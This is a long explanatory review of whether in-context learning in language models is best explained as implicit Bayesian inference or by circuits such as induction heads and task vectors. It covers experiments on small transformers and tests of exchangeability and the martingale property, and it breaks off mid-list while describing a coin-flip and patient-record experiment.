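# How prompts elicit default behaviour in language models: implicit Bayesian inference versus circuit-level explanations

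## The two explanations and what would separate them

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers set its internal parameters, called weights, during training, and the weights stay fixed while people use the model. The same network can still translate a word, classify a film review or answer in the voice of a pirate, depending on the prompt, which is the text that precedes its output. When material in the prompt changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights, this is usually called in-context learning. The material often consists of worked examples, called demonstrations or shots, each usually an input together with its answer.

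Researchers have two explanations for how prompts elicit default behaviour. In the Bayesian explanation, the prompt is evidence about something hidden, such as which task is in play or what sort of character is speaking, and the model's predictions change with that evidence roughly as Bayes' rule would require. In the circuit explanation, identifiable components inside the network copy information from earlier in the prompt, move it to where the answer forms and combine it there. Whether both explanations can be true depends largely on how strongly each is stated.

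### From prompt to next token

The language models discussed here are almost all transformers. A transformer receives its prompt as tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. A layer can only add to the stream, but what it adds may cancel something an earlier layer added.

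The stream after layer ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ − 1, plus the outputs of layer ℓ's attention heads, plus the output of its multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The heads work in parallel, moving information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Each head computes a "query" at the current position and a "key" at every position available to it, scores how well they match, and brings over a mixture of information weighted towards the best matches. Which positions a head draws on is separable from what information it moves. The MLP acts after the heads and transforms the vector at each position independently of the others. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and rescales the scores into probabilities.

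Default behaviour here means what a model does when the prompt gives no examples or instructions to do otherwise. For a base model, one that has only learned to predict text, the default is a likely continuation, and this may have little to do with what the model is able to do. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested base models on six simple tasks, such as producing a word's opposite or its French translation, using only questions that the same model answered correctly after ten demonstrations. Without demonstrations, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, gave the wanted answer only 5.5% of the time, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 only 8.2% of the time, even though both were able to answer the questions.

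A chat model has gone through further training, called post-training, which makes the helpful Assistant its default persona, or character with stable traits. A prompt that changes the model's behaviour therefore has to displace something that training put there on purpose. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) represents the starting point of such models as a neutral persona. It uses target personas to which the model initially gives low probability, some of them made up of behaviours that post-training suppresses.

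### The Bayesian account

The standard statement comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Their opening example is a prompt with two completed sentences, "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by the unfinished "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 puts most probability on "Polish". Nothing in the prompt names the task. But text that goes from a name to a nationality is typical of short biographies, and a system that had worked out what sort of text it was dealing with would know how to go on. The sort of text is a latent concept: an unobserved variable that would explain the words in the prompt. The model's prediction is then an average over concepts:

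p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept) × p(concept | prompt), summed over all concepts.

Strictly, the first factor also depends on the prompt, since "Polish" follows from Marie Curie and not from the concept of a biography alone. The second factor is the posterior, the probability of the concept given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the prior (the probability of the concept before any evidence) times the likelihood (the probability of the prompt if the concept were true). Xie and colleagues proved, for a class of artificial languages, that the right concept comes to dominate the posterior as demonstrations accumulate.

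To see how the formula behaves, suppose a prompt contains film reviews with the labels swapped, so that favourable reviews are labelled "negative" and hostile ones "positive". There are two concepts, ordinary labelling and swapped labelling, and swapped labelling starts at odds of 1 to 99. The reviews are lukewarm enough that each label shown has a probability of 0.3 under ordinary labelling and 0.9 under swapped labelling. Each demonstration therefore triples the odds of swapped labelling.

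| Demonstrations | Odds for swapped labelling | Log-odds | Probability of swapped labelling | Probability of a swapped label on the next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | −4.60 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 3 : 99 | −3.50 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 9 : 99 | −2.40 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 27 : 99 | −1.30 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 81 : 99 | −0.20 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 243 : 99 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 729 : 99 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

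Each demonstration carries the same evidence, but the change looks sudden when expressed in probabilities. The first demonstration moves the concept from 0.01 to 0.03, while the fifth moves it from 0.45 to 0.71. The third column shows the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Every demonstration adds the same 1.10 to the log-odds, which is the logarithm of 3. In general, the log posterior odds equal the log prior odds plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and the contributions of independent pieces of evidence add up.

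An experimenter can observe the values in the last column, which differ from those in the column before it. After four demonstrations, the swapped label is already the more likely answer, but the swapped concept still has a probability slightly below one half. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the probability of the concept-matching answer equals the probability of the concept. This assumption about how belief maps onto behaviour is probably harmless for yes-or-no questions about a persona, but in this example it would put the turning point one demonstration early.

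### The circuit account

A circuit is a set of model components, and the connections between them, that together compute an identifiable function. The best-known circuit relevant to prompts is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it last time. Given the sequence A B … A, it predicts B.

Suppose a story contains the name Dursley, which the model receives as two tokens, "Durs" and "ley", and "Durs" later appears again. In the first layer, a head at the original "ley" attends to the previous token and records in the residual stream that it was "Durs". In the second layer, a head at the new "Durs" forms a query for positions preceded by "Durs", which matches the key at the original "ley". The head attends to that position and copies the token's identity, which raises the score of "ley" as the next token. Elhage and colleagues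 identify the shifted key as the central trick, since a search for an earlier "Durs" would otherwise find "Durs" itself and not the token after it. If "Durs" has not appeared before, the head attends to the first token in the text and contributes nothing.

The circuit needs two layers because the original "ley" and the second "Durs" initially have no information in common, as Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. One layer has to create the link before another can use it.

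This mechanism handles repetition, and with looser matching it can handle near-repetition. But when a prompt demonstrates "hot → cold" and then gives the query "tall", there is nothing to copy, because "short" doesn't appear in the prompt. The model has to represent the task itself. A task vector is any direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) that encodes which task the prompt sets. A function vector is a task vector built using a method from Todd and colleagues. They run the model on many prompts that demonstrate a task and record each attention head's average output at the final token. Then they run the model on prompts whose labels have been shuffled, so that the task is no longer recoverable, and replace one head's output with its recorded average. They measure how much this raises the probability of the correct answer, average the effect over many tasks,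 and keep the heads where it is largest (ten of 448 in GPT-J). The function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs for the task in question. To test it, they add it to the stream in a prompt without demonstrations and check whether the model performs the task.

Function vectors fit a broader idea that directions in the residual stream represent recognisable properties of the text. The term "feature" can mean either such a property or the direction that encodes it. In the simplest version of this idea, the linear representation hypothesis, the stream at any moment is a weighted sum of feature directions that hardly interfere with one another.

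Two interventions make this picture testable. Ablation removes or neutralises a component, most simply by multiplying its output by zero, to see which behaviour disappears. Activation steering adds a direction d to the stream, changing v to v + m·d, where m sets the strength. A common way to find d is to average the activations over prompts that show some trait and subtract the average over prompts that don't. Ablation tests whether the model needs a component for a behaviour, while steering tests whether adding a direction is enough to produce the behaviour, and a positive result on one test doesn't determine the result of the other.

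### Could both be true?

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for describing any computing system, which Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) restate for artificial systems in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*. The computational level describes the system's goal, inputs and outputs. The algorithmic level describes the representations and procedure that turn the inputs into the outputs. The implementation level describes how the procedure runs in neurons, software or hardware. In one of their examples, the travelling salesman problem, the goal is to find the shortest route through every city. Heuristic search is one procedure for finding a good route, and the heuristic itself may be hand-written rules or a neural network. Asking whether such a system is "really" symbolic or "really" neural is confused, since it can be symbolic at one level and neural at another.

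The same may hold here. "Weigh the concepts by the evidence and average their predictions" describes what the model computes, while "find the earlier occurrence and copy its successor" describes a procedure, which particular heads and weight matrices implement. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction for theories of the mind. It keeps symbolic theories as descriptions of the problem and uses neural networks to explain how a mind approximates the solution.

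The division seems to work in at least one case. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023), a survey, describes work by Edelman and colleagues on transformers trained on sequences in which each token's probability depends only on the token before it. These models develop statistical induction heads, which attend to all earlier occurrences of the current token, not just one, and their predictions approach the best that Bayes' rule allows. A simple example shows how counting by attention can approximate Bayesian inference. Suppose only B and C can follow the current token, and so far B has followed it three times and C once. A head that averages over those occurrences predicts B with probability 0.75, while Bayes' rule, starting with every mixture of B and C equally likely, gives 0.67. After forty occurrences in the same proportion, the figures are 0.75 and 0.74.

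But this reconciliation can be too easy. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that unless we interpret what happens inside a trained network, we can say only that, at the algorithmic level, its representations are the vectors and its algorithm is the sequence of operations it runs. That is true of every network, so it doesn't explain how any particular one works. A Bayesian description of the outputs doesn't identify the algorithm either, because many procedures can produce the same outputs, and most of them don't calculate a posterior.

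A stronger Bayesian claim is that the model holds a posterior over concepts in its activations and updates it as the prompt goes on. This claim describes a procedure, as the induction-head account does, so the two can conflict. Bigelow and colleagues partly adopt the stronger claim by treating a direction in the residual stream as the model's degree of belief, but they leave open how the updating works and whether it resembles known algorithms for approximate inference.

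### What each account rules out

An explanation compatible with every result is of little use, so we need to know which results would count against these two. We can start with a strict Bayesian reader, meaning any system whose predictions follow the formula exactly, and give it interchangeable demonstrations, each drawn independently from the same task.

- The order of the demonstrations makes no difference. Five of them can stand in 120 orders, and the posterior is the same after each.
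- Evidence adds up in log-odds. A demonstration of given strength moves the log-odds by the same amount whether it comes first or fortieth, so the probability of the concept follows an S-shaped curve.
- A concept with a prior of zero stays at zero, since any finite amount of evidence multiplied by nothing is nothing. Xie and colleagues' proof accordingly assumes that the prompt's concept is among those the prior covers.

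*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) works out the first of these in detail. Statisticians call a sequence exchangeable if every reordering of it is equally probable. By a theorem of de Finetti, under mild conditions, a system that treats its data as exchangeable must predict as if it were doing Bayesian inference about a hidden variable, and the converse also holds. So for independent examples, order-invariance is equivalent to Bayesian inference. The paper also derives a further requirement, the martingale property. If a model has seen the outcomes for 50 patients in a drug trial, its forecast for the next patient must equal its forecast for a later one, averaged over everything it might itself generate for the patients in between, because outcomes it generates are not new evidence about the drug.

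Ordinary text is not exchangeable, so a model trained on it may be right to treat order as informative. Even in Xie and colleagues' derivation, the demonstrations factor apart only approximately, with a bounded error for each one. An order effect therefore refutes a strict Bayesian account, in which order should not matter, but a looser one may survive if it can predict the size of the effect.

Circuit explanations make different predictions, which can be tested by removing attention heads. If certain heads produce a behaviour, removing them should eliminate that behaviour and leave others intact, while removing the same number of heads at random should not do the same damage. If an ablation disrupts the model's grammar as well as its ability to follow demonstrations, the removed heads are important, but they are not a circuit specifically for following demonstrations. A null result is harder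 to interpret, because another head may take over the function of the one removed.

A well-specified mechanism also lets us predict where a behaviour should appear. An induction head matches tokens regardless of their meaning, so it should work on gibberish. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a random string of tokens repeated three times, quite unlike anything in training, and the heads attended where the theory predicted.

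The two accounts rarely make predictions about the same thing. The Bayesian formula does not specify which attention heads matter, and the induction-head account, as it stands, does not predict how many demonstrations it takes to overturn a default. Many experiments can therefore support or undermine one account without testing the other.

### Fitting after the fact

Both accounts can also absorb results they didn't predict. A Bayesian can choose the prior, the likelihoods and the list of concepts. In the example above, swapped labelling overtook ordinary labelling between the fourth and fifth demonstration. A concept that starts at 1 to 24 and gains only 2 to 1 with each demonstration also crosses there, so the crossing point alone doesn't determine the starting odds or the gain. If the change comes later than expected, a Bayesian can also discount the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues let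 the evidence grow as N^(1−α), where N is the number of demonstrations, because earlier work had found that each additional demonstration counts for less. With α at 0.5, the concept in the example needs 16 demonstrations to reach 0.45 and 25 to reach 0.71, instead of four and five. A switch at either five or twenty demonstrations can therefore be reported as Bayesian learning.

The Bayesian model can still be tested. Bigelow and colleagues fit four numbers, including the prior odds, to the observed behaviour, then test the fit on steering strengths they had held back, where its predictions could have failed. This test can't show that the language model had the fitted prior before anyone looked at its answers.

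Circuit researchers have freedom in choosing which heads to study. Todd and colleagues choose heads that raise the probability of the right answer on a set of tasks, so the later finding that those heads help with those tasks partly reflects how they were selected. The number of heads is also adjustable, and they use ten for GPT-J and 100 for the largest Llama 2. Tests whose results the selection didn't guarantee are stronger evidence, such as adding the vector to ordinary sentences that look nothing like a list of demonstrations. Elhage and colleagues raise the same worry about their own work. They first looked at certain heads because those heads drew strongly on an earlier one, then cited that connection in support of their theory. They answer that a strong connection need not have been the kind that matches like with like, but it was.

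Researchers can test either explanation by fixing its free choices on one set of observations and then predicting another. The Bayesian account also allows a stricter test, in which an experimenter trains a small model from scratch on text she generates herself. She decides how often each task appears in that text, so she knows what the prior ought to be before she prompts the model. She couldn't work out the prior of a commercial model this way, because its training text is vast and mostly unpublished.

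## Small transformers trained on tasks the experimenter knows

An experimenter who has generated all of a model's training text can compare the exact posterior with both the model's answers and its activations. The models in these experiments are small, and some train only on rolls of loaded dice, in about ten minutes on a single graphics card.

### Documents with a hidden concept

Xie and colleagues prove their theorem for documents that come from a mixture of hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model steps through a series of hidden states, each depending only on the one before, and emits a token at every step. Here, a concept is a table of probabilities for moving from one hidden state to another. To generate a document, one draws a concept from the prior and runs the model with that concept's table. For biographies, the hidden states might be name, nationality and occupation, and the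 table would make that order likely.

Biographies go from name to nationality to occupation, but a prompt full of demonstrations goes from name to nationality and then to another name. The step from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" has a low probability under the biography concept, so it may count as evidence against the concept the model ought to infer. Each further demonstration adds another such unlikely step. The theorem gives a condition under which the evidence inside the demonstrations outweighs the misleading evidence between them.

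Let θ* be the concept behind the prompt and θ any rival. After n demonstrations, Bayes' rule gives

weight of θ relative to θ* = [p(θ) / p(θ*)] × exp(n · r),

where r is the log-likelihood ratio between θ and θ*, averaged over the demonstrations. If r settles at a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially. With r at −0.5, for instance, twenty demonstrations divide it by about 22,000.

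To find out when r is negative, Xie and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two agree. For each of the k tokens in a demonstration, they take the divergence between the predictions of the two concepts. The rival loses if

KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > ε(start) + ε(delimiter).

The terms on the right bound the disruption at the start of each demonstration and at the delimiter, such as a line break, that separates it from its neighbour. Longer demonstrations increase the left side without changing the right. Their inputs provide evidence as well as their answers, since every token can help distinguish the concepts. If the condition holds for every rival, the most probable answer under the training distribution becomes the best possible answer as n goes to infinity. Some rivals may be too similar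 to θ* to satisfy the condition, but then their predictions are similar too, and under further conditions the extra error falls roughly as 1/k.

The proof needs several assumptions besides a prior that covers the prompt's concept. Under that concept, every hidden state must be able to follow every other, since otherwise a single odd transition could give the whole prompt zero probability. Delimiters can't be much more typical of one concept than of another, and demonstrations have to begin roughly as text normally begins after a delimiter. The largest assumption is that the language model fits its training distribution perfectly. The theorem therefore describes an ideal predictor and doesn't use any property of transformers. It also guarantees only that the top-ranked answer is right in the limit, so we can infer little from it about the model's probabilities after five demonstrations.

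### Real networks on GINC

Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called GINC (Generative In-Context learning) to test whether trained networks behave like the ideal predictor. The training text contained 1,000 documents, or about 10 million tokens, from an equal mixture of five concepts. The prompts contained up to 64 demonstrations, each 3 to 10 tokens long. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, as the theory predicts.

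With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and the longest prompts, a 4-layer transformer reached 60% accuracy, a 12-layer one 81% and a 16-layer one 85%. The two larger models predicted held-out text equally well, and Xie and colleagues suggest that size helps in some way that the training loss doesn't measure. However, the difference in accuracy between those two models is within the error bars. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary, reached 96% with slightly fewer parameters than the smallest transformer. LSTMs have no attention heads, so induction heads can't be necessary for in-context learning of this sort.

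In-context learning depended on the latent concepts. When the training documents all came from one concept, more demonstrations didn't help. Training on random transitions, which exposed the model to every possible pair of neighbouring tokens, didn't produce in-context learning either. A model trained on the usual five concepts also failed on prompts from five new ones, as expected if the model does Bayesian inference, since a concept with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero.

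Xie and colleagues took ten sets of four demonstrations and tried all 24 orders of each. Accuracy differed by 10 to 40% between orders of the same set, much as others had found with GPT-3. Exact inference might produce part of this difference, since reordering the demonstrations changes the joins between them, and a predictor trained on continuous documents treats those joins as real transitions. But the 4-layer transformer used in the test fit its training text much less well than it could have, so the order effect could equally come from a failure to do the inference properly. Since the concepts are known, one could settle this by calculating how much the exact predictor's accuracy varies across the same 24 orders.

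The other finding came from a variant with 12 concepts and nearly deterministic transitions, where the model was more accurate with no demonstrations than with a few, then recovered as the number grew. Xie and colleagues hypothesize that the unfamiliar structure of a prompt initially interferes with the model's predictions. The theorem concerns only the limit of many demonstrations, so it is compatible with such a dip but does not predict one.

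### Weights that follow the posterior

The GINC experiments compare a theory with a network's outputs. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for the posterior inside the network. They trained small transformers on three kinds of sequence:

- rolls of a loaded six-sided die;
- inputs and noisy outputs of a hidden linear rule, so that predicting the next output amounts to regression;
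- Markov chains over six symbols, in which the next symbol depends on the current one and on a hidden table of probabilities.

In the basic experiments, each model had three equally likely tasks to learn (three dice, for example), and no label showed which task had generated each sequence.

Suppose that dice A, B and C show a six with probability 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and that each die's other faces are equally likely. Before the first roll, each die has a one-third probability of being the one rolled. After a single six, Bayes' rule changes these probabilities to 0.125 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.625 for C. The probability that the same die shows another six is the average of the three dice's probabilities of a six, weighted by these new values, which is 0.375.

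Yan and colleagues claim that the model's activations contain these same three numbers. To get the task vector for die A, they average the hidden state (the residual stream at one layer and position) over many sequences from A, late enough that the die is no longer in doubt, and subtract the average over all three dice. At any earlier point, they propose,

hidden state ≈ shared average + Σ (weight × task vector) + vector for the latest token,

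where the weights are non-negative, sum to one and approximately equal the posterior. After one six, the task part of the hidden state should be 0.125 of A's vector, 0.25 of B's and 0.625 of C's. The three task vectors are the corners of a triangle, and the hidden state should start near its centre and move towards the corner for the true die as the rolls accumulate.

This is the stronger Bayesian claim. It could easily have been false, because training rewards good predictions, and a network might make them without any such triangle.

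The weighted-average formula fitted the middle layers well. At the end of a sequence, the task and the latest token together explained more than 90% of the variation in the hidden states at every layer that Yan and colleagues report. In the last two layers of the Markov-chain model, however, the formula explained only 60% and 52% of the variation. Those layers seem to turn the task and token into a prediction, so the two no longer contribute separately.

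Explained variation is a weak test. At layer 3 of the Markov-chain model, the formula explained 90% of the variation with the real task vectors, but in a control it also explained 58% with random vectors of the same length. Comparison with the exact posterior distinguishes the real vectors from random ones much better. On held-out sequences, the weights on the real task vectors accounted for 98% of the variation in the posterior, compared with 16% for the weights on the random vectors. A method that clustered the hidden states without using task labels recovered essentially the same vectors, so the labels didn't create the pattern. The experimenters had also set the prior to one third for each task, so it could not be adjusted to improve the fit.

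To test whether the later layers use the weights, Yan and colleagues set the weights directly. At each position, they replaced the part of the hidden state that lay in the plane of the triangle with a random mixture of the task vectors, say 0.2 of A, 0.5 of B and 0.3 of C. If the rest of the network uses the weights as a posterior, its output should match the average of the three dice's predictions, weighted in those proportions. The intervention reduced the KL divergence from that target from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. In the regression task, it reduced the root-mean-square error from 2.8 to 1.1, which still leaves a sizeable gap.

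The divergence rose to between 0.14 and 0.20 when Yan and colleagues relabelled the corners of the Markov-chain triangle or rotated them within the plane, so it matters which corner stands for which task. They also considered whether the network picks only the most heavily weighted task. That rule does well near the corners and badly in the middle of the triangle, whereas the steered model's error stayed low throughout.

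How the network arrives at the weights is less clear. Yan and colleagues analyse only the hidden states, so they don't identify the attention heads that gather the evidence. For dice, at least, the log-probability of the rolls under a given die is just the number of ones times the log-probability of a one, plus the number of twos times the log-probability of a two, and so on. Heads that average over earlier tokens would supply most of what the network needs to compute this. Yan and colleagues also prove that if the hidden state has the proposed form, then under some further conditions two more transformer layers can turn it into the Bayesian prediction as accurately as one likes. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but training might produce different ones.

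### From retrieving tasks to learning new ones

Suppose the model trained on dice A, B and C is shown 100 rolls of a new die, 90 of them sixes. A strict Bayesian predictor whose prior includes only those three dice will be practically certain that this is die C and give another six a probability of 0.5, because its prior gives the new die zero probability. If the prior instead treats every possible die as equally likely, Bayes' rule gives another six a probability of (sixes + 1) / (rolls + 6), or 0.86 in this case, which is little more than counting. Yan and colleagues call reliance on the list of known tasks "Bayesian task retrieval" and reliance on counts or similar statistics "extrapolative task learning".

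Three years earlier, Raventós, Paul and colleagues had found that the number of training tasks largely determines which of these a transformer does (*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, 2023). Their tasks were linear rules in eight dimensions, and each prompt gave up to 16 examples of one rule. They drew a finite list of rules from a Gaussian distribution, trained a transformer on that list and tested it on new rules from the same distribution. They compared it with two ideal predictors. One averages the rules on the list, weighting each by its posterior probability given the prompt. The other is ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the estimated rule towards zero. Ridge regression is the Bayesian answer when the prior is the full Gaussian distribution.

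With up to about 64 training rules, the transformer matched the list-based predictor and did badly on new rules. With more rules, it moved towards ridge regression much faster than the list-based predictor, which also improves as the list gets longer. Below a threshold somewhere between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ rules (16,384 and 32,768), training on more sequences per rule made the transformer more like the list-based predictor. Above that threshold, it made the transformer more like ridge regression, even though the list-based predictor would have had a lower training loss.

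Raventós and colleagues tested whether the model had simply blurred a list of rules too long to remember. They spread each rule on the list into a small cloud, using the width that worked best on new rules, and the transformer still did better than the blurred list. They also found that the threshold grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, from about 2¹⁴ rules at eight dimensions to 2¹⁶ at 32. The number of rules needed to cover the space grows exponentially with dimension, so the model can't have succeeded by having seen something close to every rule.

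Raventós and colleagues called this behaviour non-Bayesian, which is correct if the prior covers only the tasks in the training data. The behaviour refutes a Bayesian account with that prior. But ridge regression is also exact Bayesian inference, with a broader prior. The model behaves as if it had inferred the distribution from which the training tasks were drawn.

Why would it do that, when sticking to the list would reduce its loss? Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, answer with a second layer of Bayesian inference, this time over predictors. They describe a transformer's output as a mixture of a memorising predictor, which uses the list, and a generalising predictor, which uses the broader distribution. After N training steps on D tasks, the log-odds of memorising over generalising are

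η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β.

ΔL is how much memorising lowers the average training loss, and the last term penalises memorising for its extra complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. A list of a thousand tasks makes a much larger file than a formula for ridge regression. α, β and γ are free parameters. The exponent 1 − α plays the same role as in Bigelow and colleagues' model, except that here the evidence comes from training.

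Early in training the penalty dominates, so the model generalises. The evidence for memorising then builds up and may eventually overtake the penalty, at which point the model loses its ability to handle new tasks. Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch:

N* = [ΔK(D)^β / (γ · ΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α)).

More tasks mean a larger penalty and, usually, a smaller advantage for memorising, so the time of the switch should grow faster than in proportion to D. It did in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments with coloured balls drawn from urns, which closely resemble the loaded dice, although the last two observations deviated from the predicted curve.

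Wurgaft and colleagues put their prior over predictors to a fairly demanding test, which matters because such a prior could let a Bayesian account explain any result. In each setting, they used three fitted parameters to account for 11 training runs, including conditions they had left out of the fit. The predictions explained an average of 97% of the variation in the transformers' outputs on regression and agreed with the outputs 92% of the time on a classification task. However, these tests used only sequences from the training tasks, in settings where two predictors were enough to describe nearly everything the model did. Wurgaft and colleagues also acknowledge that compressed file size is a rough measure of complexity.

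Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens when there are very many tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that models above the threshold only got closer to ridge regression with training, and that training a smaller model for four times as long, to 2 million steps, didn't move its threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues find a slow drift towards memorising even at high diversity, which would make the threshold depend partly on training time. They plot this drift for the urns, so it doesn't directly contradict the regression result. Their formula also allows the switch to memorising to come arbitrarily late when the two predictors give almost the same answers.

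Yan and colleagues gave three major tasks 90% of the training data and divided the remaining 10% among as many as 1,024 minor ones. Adding minor tasks moved the models from retrieval to learning, but it also left less data for each minor task. When they held the amount per task constant, the transition disappeared over the range they could test. Making the network wider or training it for longer only postponed the transition. These results suggest that a shortage of data per task causes the transition, which fits Wurgaft and colleagues' account fairly well.

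Yan and colleagues consider it consistent with the threshold in regression too. That is less obvious, because extra data per task had pushed models away from retrieval above that threshold, but 1,024 tasks is far below 2¹⁴. The timing also differs from Wurgaft and colleagues' account. With many minor tasks, Yan and colleagues' models moved from retrieval towards learning during training, rather than the other way. Perhaps this is because three tasks supplied nine-tenths of the data and were easy to learn early.

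### Separate directions for known and new tasks

The same trained model can retrieve some tasks and learn others. The learning probably can't all happen in the triangle, because three task vectors span only a two-dimensional plane, while the probabilities of a six-sided die can vary in five independent ways. Yan and colleagues prove a general version of this point. If new tasks can vary in many more ways than the task vectors allow, and small changes in the hidden state produce only small changes in the prediction, an accurate model has to represent the new tasks partly outside the space of the task vectors.

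They looked for that other part in a small set of directions that matter for minor tasks and are at right angles to the task vectors. They then suppressed either the task-vector directions or this second set, and measured the damage separately for known and new tasks. The figures below give the damage as a percentage of the benefit the model normally gets from context. At 100%, context no longer helps, and above that the model does worse than it would without context.

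| Sequences | Task-vector directions suppressed: known tasks | Task-vector directions suppressed: new tasks | Other directions suppressed: known tasks | Other directions suppressed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. Because both interventions were selective, the result cannot be explained by new tasks being more fragile than known ones, or the reverse, as it could have been if only one were selective. A circuit explanation predicts this sort of result, with directions in place of attention heads. Suppressing the same number of random directions did only 2 to 3% damage.

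The method partly explains the size of the effect on new tasks. Yan and colleagues chose the second set of directions by optimisation, and when suppressing them they subtracted more than the whole component, which is harsher than an ordinary ablation. The evidence that the two sets are nearly orthogonal comes from changes during training, because the search in this test considered only orthogonal directions. At first, hidden states for new tasks lay largely within the space of the task vectors. In models trained on many tasks, they moved out until the overlap was no greater than chance. Two random directions in a 128-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway, so the movement is more informative than the final angle. The new directions also carry the statistics that learning requires, such as counts of each die face.

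### Brackets that no recent window can summarise

In all of these tasks, once the task is known, predicting the next token requires only the latest one. Yan and colleagues got similar results for chains in which each token depends on as many as ten earlier tokens, but not when they removed the limit.

Their counterexample uses strings of 20 brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. There are 16,796 such strings, and each is a separate task. To make a training sequence, they placed the brackets of one string, in order, among random digits. A transformer learned to predict these sequences almost optimally, but its hidden states didn't settle into a task vector plus a vector for recent tokens. Where a bracket had to match one from much earlier, the last three brackets explained almost none of the variation in the hidden state. The number of brackets still open explained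 16 to 42%, while the complete sequence of brackets so far explained about 97%, so the hidden state stored the whole history.

Bayes' rule still applies to this example. Each new bracket rules out some of the 16,796 strings, and the posterior is spread over those that remain. If all the strings are equally likely, the probability of each next bracket depends only on how many brackets have appeared and how many are still open, so the model was storing more than it needed. Almost perfect Bayesian predictions therefore don't guarantee that the network contains a set of weights on task vectors.

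For dice and Markov chains with three known tasks, the Bayesian and circuit-level explanations describe the same process. The network represents a close approximation to the exact posterior as weights on particular directions, and changing those weights changes the prediction accordingly. It is not known whether ordinary language permits such a compact summary. Yan and colleagues report a similar movement towards a corner when Llama 3.1 8B reads statements by a persona, but nobody can calculate the exact posterior there for comparison.

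## Reordered examples and coin flips: direct tests of Bayes' rule

Some consequences of Bayes' rule hold for any prior, so researchers can test them even on large language models, whose priors are unknown. Most of the tests use coin flips, where the correct prediction can be calculated in one line of arithmetic.

### The martingale property

Suppose a coin has come up heads 7 times in 10 tosses, and that every bias was equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives heads a probability of (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2) on the next toss, or 8/12. Now let the predictor generate the next toss itself, by sampling from its own prediction, and update on the result as though it were real. Two times in three it generates heads, and its prediction rises to 9/13. One time in three it generates tails, and its prediction falls to 8/13. The average is

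2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 26/39 = 8/12,

which is where it started. The same is true after two invented tosses or two hundred. Individual runs wander, but their average can't move. This is the martingale property, which the drug-trial forecasts had to satisfy. In symbols, for every k,

p(next toss is heads | data) = p(k-th toss from now is heads | data).

Exchangeability, or indifference to order, implies the martingale property, so a model that violates this property on coin flips can't be doing exact Bayesian inference about a fixed coin, with any prior. But a predictor can have the martingale property without being exchangeable. One example is a predictor that moves its probability of heads a tenth of the way towards each new outcome. From 0.70, it goes to 0.73 after heads and 0.63 after tails, and the average of these, weighted by its own predicted probabilities, is still 0.70. However,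 it gives later tosses more weight than earlier ones, so reordering them can change its prediction.

### Letting a model continue the data

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3 at two sizes, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave each model a set of observations and had it generate many possible continuations. The observations were of three kinds:

- flips of a coin with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7;
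- numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of −1, 0 or 1 and a standard deviation of 1;
- short text records of patients, whose probability of having a disease was 0.7 with a certain symptom and 0.3 without it.

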